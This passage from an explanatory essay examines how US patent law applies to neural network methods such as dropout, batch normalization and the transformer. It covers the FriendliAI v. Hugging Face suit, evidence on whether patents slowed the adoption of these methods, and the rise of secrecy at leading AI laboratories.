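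John Squires, the office's new director, then took up the case with two senior colleagues. On 26 September their panel threw out the eligibility rejection. It accepted that the claims contained mathematics, which DeepMind had not disputed, but found that taken as a whole they improved how the model itself works. The panel noted that the model preserved what it had learned earlier and saved storage, since one network could do the work of several. It also warned that a blanket exclusion of AI inventions would endanger American leadership. The USPTO decision left the obviousness rejection in place, so DeepMind still did not have a patent.

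The decision became precedential, and so binding on the office's boards, on 4 November 2025. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the manual that examiners use. Under the revised text, a patent's description must explain the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, and the claim must include the steps that produce it.

The change showed up quickly in appeals. *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires* (Crouch, 2026) reports that the board overturned 8% to 12% of eligibility rejections for most of 2024 and early 2025, and 29% in November 2025. Borella and DeGroft (2026) found that the board still upheld 75.4% of such rejections in the last quarter of 2025, down from 88.3% in the first three quarters. In April 2026 the office issued new guidance on sworn statements that explain why an invention is a technical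 advance, and early users report success with these statements (Glass and Keane, 2026, *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*).

None of this binds the courts. A Federal Circuit panel ruled for Amazon against another machine learning patent in February 2026, according to Law360's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026), and the dental ruling followed in July. The Supreme Court has shown no sign of stepping in, and on 16 November it denied two more petitions about eligibility and computer inventions, according to Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (2026).

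### How a dropout claim would fare

The Patent Office would very likely find dropout patent-eligible today. Dropout addresses a recognised technical problem, overfitting, and the claims include the step that solves it. It also offers a saving similar to DeepMind's saving in storage, because one set of weights takes the place of several networks.

In court, a defendant would argue that claim 1 of the 2016 patent is entirely mathematics. In the claim, a computer picks random numbers, sets some outputs to zero and calculates a prediction. The defendant could cite *SAP America v. InvestPic* (2018), in which the Federal Circuit rejected a patent on analysing investments by repeatedly resampling data. The judges assumed that the technique was new and brilliant, but held that a purely mathematical advance is still abstract.

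Google's best answer is that InvestPic's patent improved the information that a computer produced, while dropout improves the network. That distinction is weaker than it sounds, because a neural network is itself a mathematical function running on a computer. The breadth of claim 1 would not help either, since it doesn't mention combining the smaller networks after training, which is where the saving over many separate networks appears. Claim 1 of the 2021 patent does require a trained network that is ready to run with all its units on, so it is probably safer on this point. The dropout patents' chances look clearly better than Recentive's were, but no Federal Circuit ruling on a comparable training method settles the matter.

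Companies can avoid the question of patent eligibility for newer methods by keeping them secret. Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues suggested in *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications* (2025) that *Recentive* might lead businesses to prefer trade secrets to patents. Secrecy suits training methods well, but dropout could not be a trade secret once the paper was public.

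### Batch normalization and the transformer

Google has patented other methods at least as basic as dropout. One is batch normalization, which makes training faster and more stable by rescaling the numbers passing through a network, using their average and spread across a small group of training examples. The Patent Office first rejected Google's application, which is common and often leads to a compromise over the wording of the claims. Google received US patent 10,417,562 on the method in September 2019.

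The next month Google received US patent 10,452,978 on the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer uses "attention", calculating how much each word in a passage should influence its treatment of every other word. Claim 1 requires an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Many chatbots use only a decoder and so fall outside that claim as worded. Google obtained a separate patent on decoder-only networks, No. 11,556,786, in January 2023.

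Transformer patents would be easier to enforce than dropout patents, because a model uses attention every time it runs and anyone can inspect the design of a model whose weights are public. If Google wanted to charge the AI industry for its inventions, it would start with the transformer patents. The Stanford database's example cases include no suit by Google over these patents, which is modest evidence that Google follows its stated policy of using patents defensively.

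### FriendliAI v. Hugging Face

Smaller companies have been more willing to sue. On 28 July 2023 the Korean start-up FriendliAI sued Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models, for patent infringement in a Delaware federal court. The patent covers a way of handling many requests to a language model at once. Akin's *Generative AI Companies Face Off in Patent Infringement Suit* (2023) identifies the accused product as Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's software for running language models.

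Language models generate one token, a word or part of a word, at each step. Suppose a server can process two requests at once. Request A needs 2 steps, B needs 10, and C, which needs 5, is waiting. A simple server finishes both A and B before starting C, so C finishes after step 15. With FriendliAI's method, C takes A's place as soon as A is done and finishes after step 7.

Possible infringement was much easier to investigate in this case than it would be in a dropout suit. Hugging Face published its software and described this feature publicly, so FriendliAI did not have to guess what was happening on another company's machines.

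Hugging Face responded on 28 July 2024, exactly a year after the lawsuit, by asking the Patent Office to review the patent (Docket Alarm, *Hugging Face, Inc. v. FriendliAI Inc*, 2024). The companies settled on 8 January 2025, and two weeks later the board closed the case before deciding whether to review the patent. FriendliAI cannot bring the same claim again, and each side pays its own legal costs, according to *Hugging Face settles suit with AI startup FriendliAI* (2025). The headline of MSPoweruser's *Hugging Face & FriendliAI settle zero-dollar patent infringement lawsuit* implies that no money changed hands, but the terms are confidential. Hugging Face may have paid for a licence, or FriendliAI may have feared losing its patent. No court ruled on whether the patent was valid or whether Hugging Face had infringed it.

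### More patents and another pledge

The number of potentially enforceable patents is growing fast. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions in patent filings published from 2014 to 2023, more than a quarter of them in 2023 alone. About 38,000 came from China and 6,300 from the United States. Many of these filings will never become enforceable patents.

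In October 2024, OpenAI, which builds on Google's transformer, pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge does not protect anyone who threatens or sues OpenAI or its users, helps others to do so, or engages in activities that "harm us or our users". Google's pledge for open-source software lists the patents it covers and defines what ends the protection. OpenAI's pledge covers all its patents, but "harm" is vague enough that a rival could not be sure whether ordinary competition would count.

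## Whether patents slowed the spread of neural network methods

Patents probably did little to slow the spread of dropout. The main deep learning libraries included it before Google received its first patent on it. When language model developers later stopped using dropout, Google stopped too, even though it owned the patents. Two older cases show that a patent can steer a researcher away from a field or keep a method out of free software. Since 2023, secrecy at the leading laboratories has probably kept more knowledge from outsiders than patents have. Commercial rivalry explains that secrecy better than patent law does.

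### Convolutional networks and NCR

A convolutional network detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image by using one set of weights at every position. Yann LeCun and colleagues developed such networks at AT&T's Bell Labs, and AT&T patented two versions. *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning neural network for character recognition* (Denker, Howard and colleagues, 1991) describes a version with pooling layers, which shrink the map of detected patterns by combining neighbouring values. *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning network for character recognition* (Denker, Howard and colleagues) describes one that has no pooling layers and moves the pattern detector two pixels at a time.

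LeCun told the story of these patents in a Twitter thread, which is reproduced in a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*. In the mid-1990s, banks began using AT&T's cheque reader, which relied on convolutional networks. AT&T split into three companies in 1996, and its lawyers gave the patents to NCR, which sold the cheque readers. LeCun stayed with AT&T, where he was now "essentially forbidden" from working on his own invention, and turned to image compression. After leaving AT&T in 2002, he went back to convolutional networks and hoped that nobody at NCR would realise what it owned. Nobody did, and he opened champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

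Patent records support only part of this account. Google Patents lists a transfer to NCR for the pooling patent of Denker and colleagues but none for the other patent, which lapsed over unpaid fees no later than late 2003. The pooling patent ran its full term. US law gives patents of that age the longer of 17 years from grant and 20 years from filing, so this one, filed in 1989, lasted until 2009, about two years after LeCun celebrated with champagne.

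The patents seem to have affected what LeCun worked on, but he also wrote that neural networks were becoming unpopular anyway. He has said elsewhere that they were hard to get working in those years, and that AT&T's lawyers would not let his group release its code. Other people kept working on convolutional networks, including Microsoft researchers who published work on them in 2003, while the pooling patent was still in force. The breakthrough of convolutional networks came in 2012, three years after the patent expired, but it also needed over a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips, which LeCun did not have in 1996.

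### SIFT and OpenCV

The patent on SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which is not a neural network, had a plainly visible effect. SIFT picks out distinctive points in a photograph and describes each one so that a program can find the same point in another photograph, even at a different size or angle. The University of British Columbia owned the US patent.

OpenCV, a widely used free library for computer vision, kept its SIFT code in a separate module for non-free methods. Users of the standard version received an error message saying that the algorithm was patented and that they would have to rebuild the library with a particular option switched on. The forum question *what is the patent status of surf/sift*, which good guy (2020) posted on 8 March 2020, two days after the patent expired, includes this message. Kato's *Better SIFT in the main repository* then described a project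 to move the code into the main library, and OpenCV shipped it there later that year.

A student could get around the restriction in an afternoon, but a company that wanted to sell a product containing SIFT needed a licence. The patent also influenced what people invented. In 2011, researchers at Willow Garage, the robotics laboratory that then supported OpenCV, published a substitute called ORB and advertised that it was free from licensing restrictions.

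### Dropout before and after the patent

Nothing similar happened to dropout. The Berkeley library Caffe, released around the end of 2013, had a dropout layer. Google's patent application became public in June 2014. Keras included dropout in 2015, as did TensorFlow that November. The Patent Office granted the first patent in August 2016. Facebook's PyTorch came out after the grant and also included dropout.

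Yearly counts of the papers or programs using dropout would be the best measure of how its use changed, but reliable counts are hard to find. In April 2019, nearly three years after the grant and two months before the second Reddit alarm, Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee's *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* called the methods "widely used in practice". The dropout settings of well-known language models give a rough picture of the years before and after. Most of the settings below come from Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, and from *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023).

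| Year | Model | Developer | Dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Networks in the dropout paper | University of Toronto | 0.5 |
| 2017 | Original transformer | Google | 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version |
| 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.1 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 0.1 |
| 2019 | T5 | Google | 0.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | None |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | None |
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | None |
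| 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | None reported |

The 2016 grant had no visible effect on this list. The move away from dropout came just after the 2019 alarm, but the timing alone doesn't show that the patents caused it. Google and its sister company DeepMind, which had nothing to fear from Google's patents, also stopped using dropout. Image researchers had a technical reason to use it less. Labach and colleagues report that batch normalization can reduce or remove the benefit of dropout in convolutional networks. Google also owns a patent on batch normalization, so switching to it would not have avoided Google's patents.

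Even a smooth rise in the number of papers using dropout could easily mask a modest deterrent effect from the patents, because the whole field was growing so fast. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 papers use dropout in one year and 540 of 2,000 use it two years later. The count has risen by 80%, but the share has fallen from 30% to 27%, and a patent might have caused the fall. Companies that worried about the patents could also have kept using dropout and stopped mentioning it.

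Google is not known to have sued anyone over dropout, and TensorFlow came with a patent licence. OpenAI released GPT-2's code for TensorFlow, so its use of dropout in 2019 is weak evidence of how developers behave without permission. Galactica, Meta's 2022 language model with 120 billion weights, is a better example. Meta publicly reported training it with dropout in PyTorch, which carries no licence from Google, though the two companies could have a private agreement. This suggests that the patent did little harm while Google did not enforce it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Google had demanded royalties in 2016.

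### Why language models stopped using it

Dropout prevents overfitting, which happens mostly when a network sees the same examples many times. Developers of large language models had so much text that they could train on each passage once. Memorising a passage does not help a model that will never see it again, so dropout had little overfitting to prevent. It still had the drawback of disabling part of the network at every training step. *One Epoch Is All You Need* argued for such single-pass training in June 2019, the same month as the Reddit alarm, and suggested a dropout rate of zero for the first pass.

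Liu and colleagues tested the practice directly. They trained a version of BERT, which fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained two versions of Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They compared training without dropout to training with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and to "early dropout", which they switched off after the first 35% of training.

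The models without dropout did best. They predicted unseen text more accurately, and the Pythia models among them were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. BERT models without dropout answered more questions correctly after further training and were marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than using none.

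The researchers plot these scores without listing them, and they describe their BERT as the base version in one place and the large version in another. Their biggest model was very small by commercial standards, but the laboratories with far larger models had already made the same choice. Liu and colleagues did, however, keep dropout on, at rates of 0.1 and 0.15, for the further training, in which BERT went through small datasets two or three times.

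### Repeated data

That exception is becoming more important because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, giving developers more reason to reuse text. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* found that a dropout rate of 0.1 was, on its own, highly effective against the damage from repeated passes, though it may be harder to use well in larger models. Researchers now decide case by case whether to use dropout. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, published in October 2026, used a dropout rate of 0.1 for its smaller models, which were trained for ten passes, and no dropout for its larger ones, which were trained for a single pass. It used attention dropout, which cuts random links between words. This resembles dropping single connections more than dropping units, so it may fall outside Google's claims.

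Other 2026 work on repeated data gets a similar benefit by randomly altering the training text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights for 100 passes over 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, its loss on unseen text (a measure of error) reached a minimum of 4.015 at pass 16 and then kept rising. When they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, the loss reached a minimum of 3.841 at pass 28.

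Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that weight decay, a much older technique that pulls all the weights towards zero during training, produced most of the reduction in loss. With stronger weight decay and retuned settings, the loss of a model with 257 million weights fell from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second training task in which they hid random input tokens. This lowered the loss of their largest model, which has 1.4 billion weights, from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that hiding tokens helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much original text.

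Google's claims as worded probably do not cover replacing one word with another, because that does not switch off any units. It is less clear whether they cover hiding a word, because the 2016 patent expressly includes the input layer.

Researchers still study dropout in smaller networks. *Dropout Universality* (2026) compared ways of varying the dropout rate while training networks for 50 passes over about 20,000 speech clips. In a simple network, concentrating dropout early in training lowered the test loss by 0.136 compared with a constant rate. For a transformer, the largest improvement was 0.036, which was within the margin of error. Dropout is therefore still useful where data are scarce.

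### Two studies of cause and effect

A simple comparison of patented and unpatented methods is misleading because companies patent what they expect to be valuable. Two economics studies avoid this problem by relying on the element of chance in who decided each case.

Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), studied patents whose validity the Federal Circuit ruled on. A computer assigns three judges to each appeal, and some judges strike down patents more readily than others, so two equally strong patents can get different rulings by chance. They found that striking down a patent raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. The effect appeared in computing, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It came entirely from patents held by large owners, which small firms built on more after they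 were struck down.

A dropout patent seems to fit that description, since it concerns computing and belongs to one of the largest companies. But the owners of the patents in the study fought over them up to an appeal court, which Google has not done with dropout. The study also measured follow-up work by citations in later patents, while most people who use dropout never apply for a patent. The study's 50% figure is best read as a warning about what enforcement could do.

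In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared human genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, counting later scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests for each gene. They also used differences in how readily examiners grant patents, since applicants have little say over which examiner handles their case. On average, gene patents made no important difference to these counts.

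This result is closer to the dropout case because the study counted scientific research as well as later patents, and because it concerned basic knowledge that was public whether or not the patent issued. The comparison is weaker for products, because a company selling a genetic test has to say which gene it tests for, whereas a company selling a trained network need not disclose that it used dropout. If anything, this difference should make a dropout patent less of a deterrent.

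An earlier study by Williams, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), measured the effect of restricting access to information, as secrecy does. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It charged companies for the data and restricted what buyers could do with them. Williams found that these genes later had 20% to 30% less research and product development than comparable genes that were public from the start. Celera's hold lasted two years at most and depended on contracts rather than patents, which did no measurable harm in the same field.

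### Calvin and Leung's three scenarios

In February 2020, Calvin and Leung described three ways AI patents might develop, which they meant as illustrations, not forecasts. Open research could continue, with each big company afraid to sue the others. Lawsuits could break out and drive research into secrecy. Or companies could share their patents in pools.

The first scenario was right about lawsuits among large companies, since no large AI developer is known to have started a major patent war over machine learning methods. Calvin and Leung named IBM as a company that might start one because its main business was struggling. IBM won about $45 million from the games company Zynga in 2024, but over decades-old patents on web technology. Small companies filed most of the machine learning suits, such as FriendliAI's against Hugging Face. The first scenario was based partly on the view that US rules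 made AI patents weak. The Patent Office has treated them more favorably since late 2025 and no wave of suits has followed, though a year is a short time to judge by.

The same scenario was wrong about how open the leading companies would be. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving the model's size, design, data and training method out of the accompanying report. Ilya Sutskever, an inventor on the dropout patents who was by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the moment. The Washington Post reported that Google had told its researchers in February 2023 to publish only after their work had gone into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to get papers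 approved for publication. One researcher there could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

The secrecy in the second scenario therefore came about without its predicted cause. Calvin and Leung, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thought that researchers might hide their work so that rivals could not patent the next step or use a paper as proof of infringement. Either worry may have played some part, but neither fits the timing. Google had held a dropout patent since 2016 and published freely for years afterwards. The rules on publishing tightened within months of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when research at Google and OpenAI began to feed directly into competing products. The time needed to file a patent does not explain a six-month delay either, since a company can file a provisional application in days and publish straight afterwards.

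Competition for researchers had earlier encouraged companies to publish. Calvin and Leung describe how Apple's secrecy made it hard to recruit machine learning researchers, who wanted to publish, and how Apple started a research journal in 2017. Laboratories still compete for researchers, but they now have much more revenue to protect. Other organizations have remained more open. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training methods in detail in January 2025, and the university groups behind the 2026 studies of repeated data released their code.

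The third scenario was patent pools. Calvin and Leung had in mind something like the group of eight companies that jointly licensed DVD technology, perhaps with ethical conditions such as refusing licences to makers of autonomous weapons. No such pool has become prominent for core AI methods. Companies have instead made separate pledges, like OpenAI's in 2024, or joined older networks that cover software in general.

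Anyone who read the 2012 dropout paper could implement the method in a few lines of code, and Google's patents could deter them only through legal risk. By contrast, someone who wants to reproduce GPT-4's training has no published description to work from, and trade secrets, unlike patents, do not expire.
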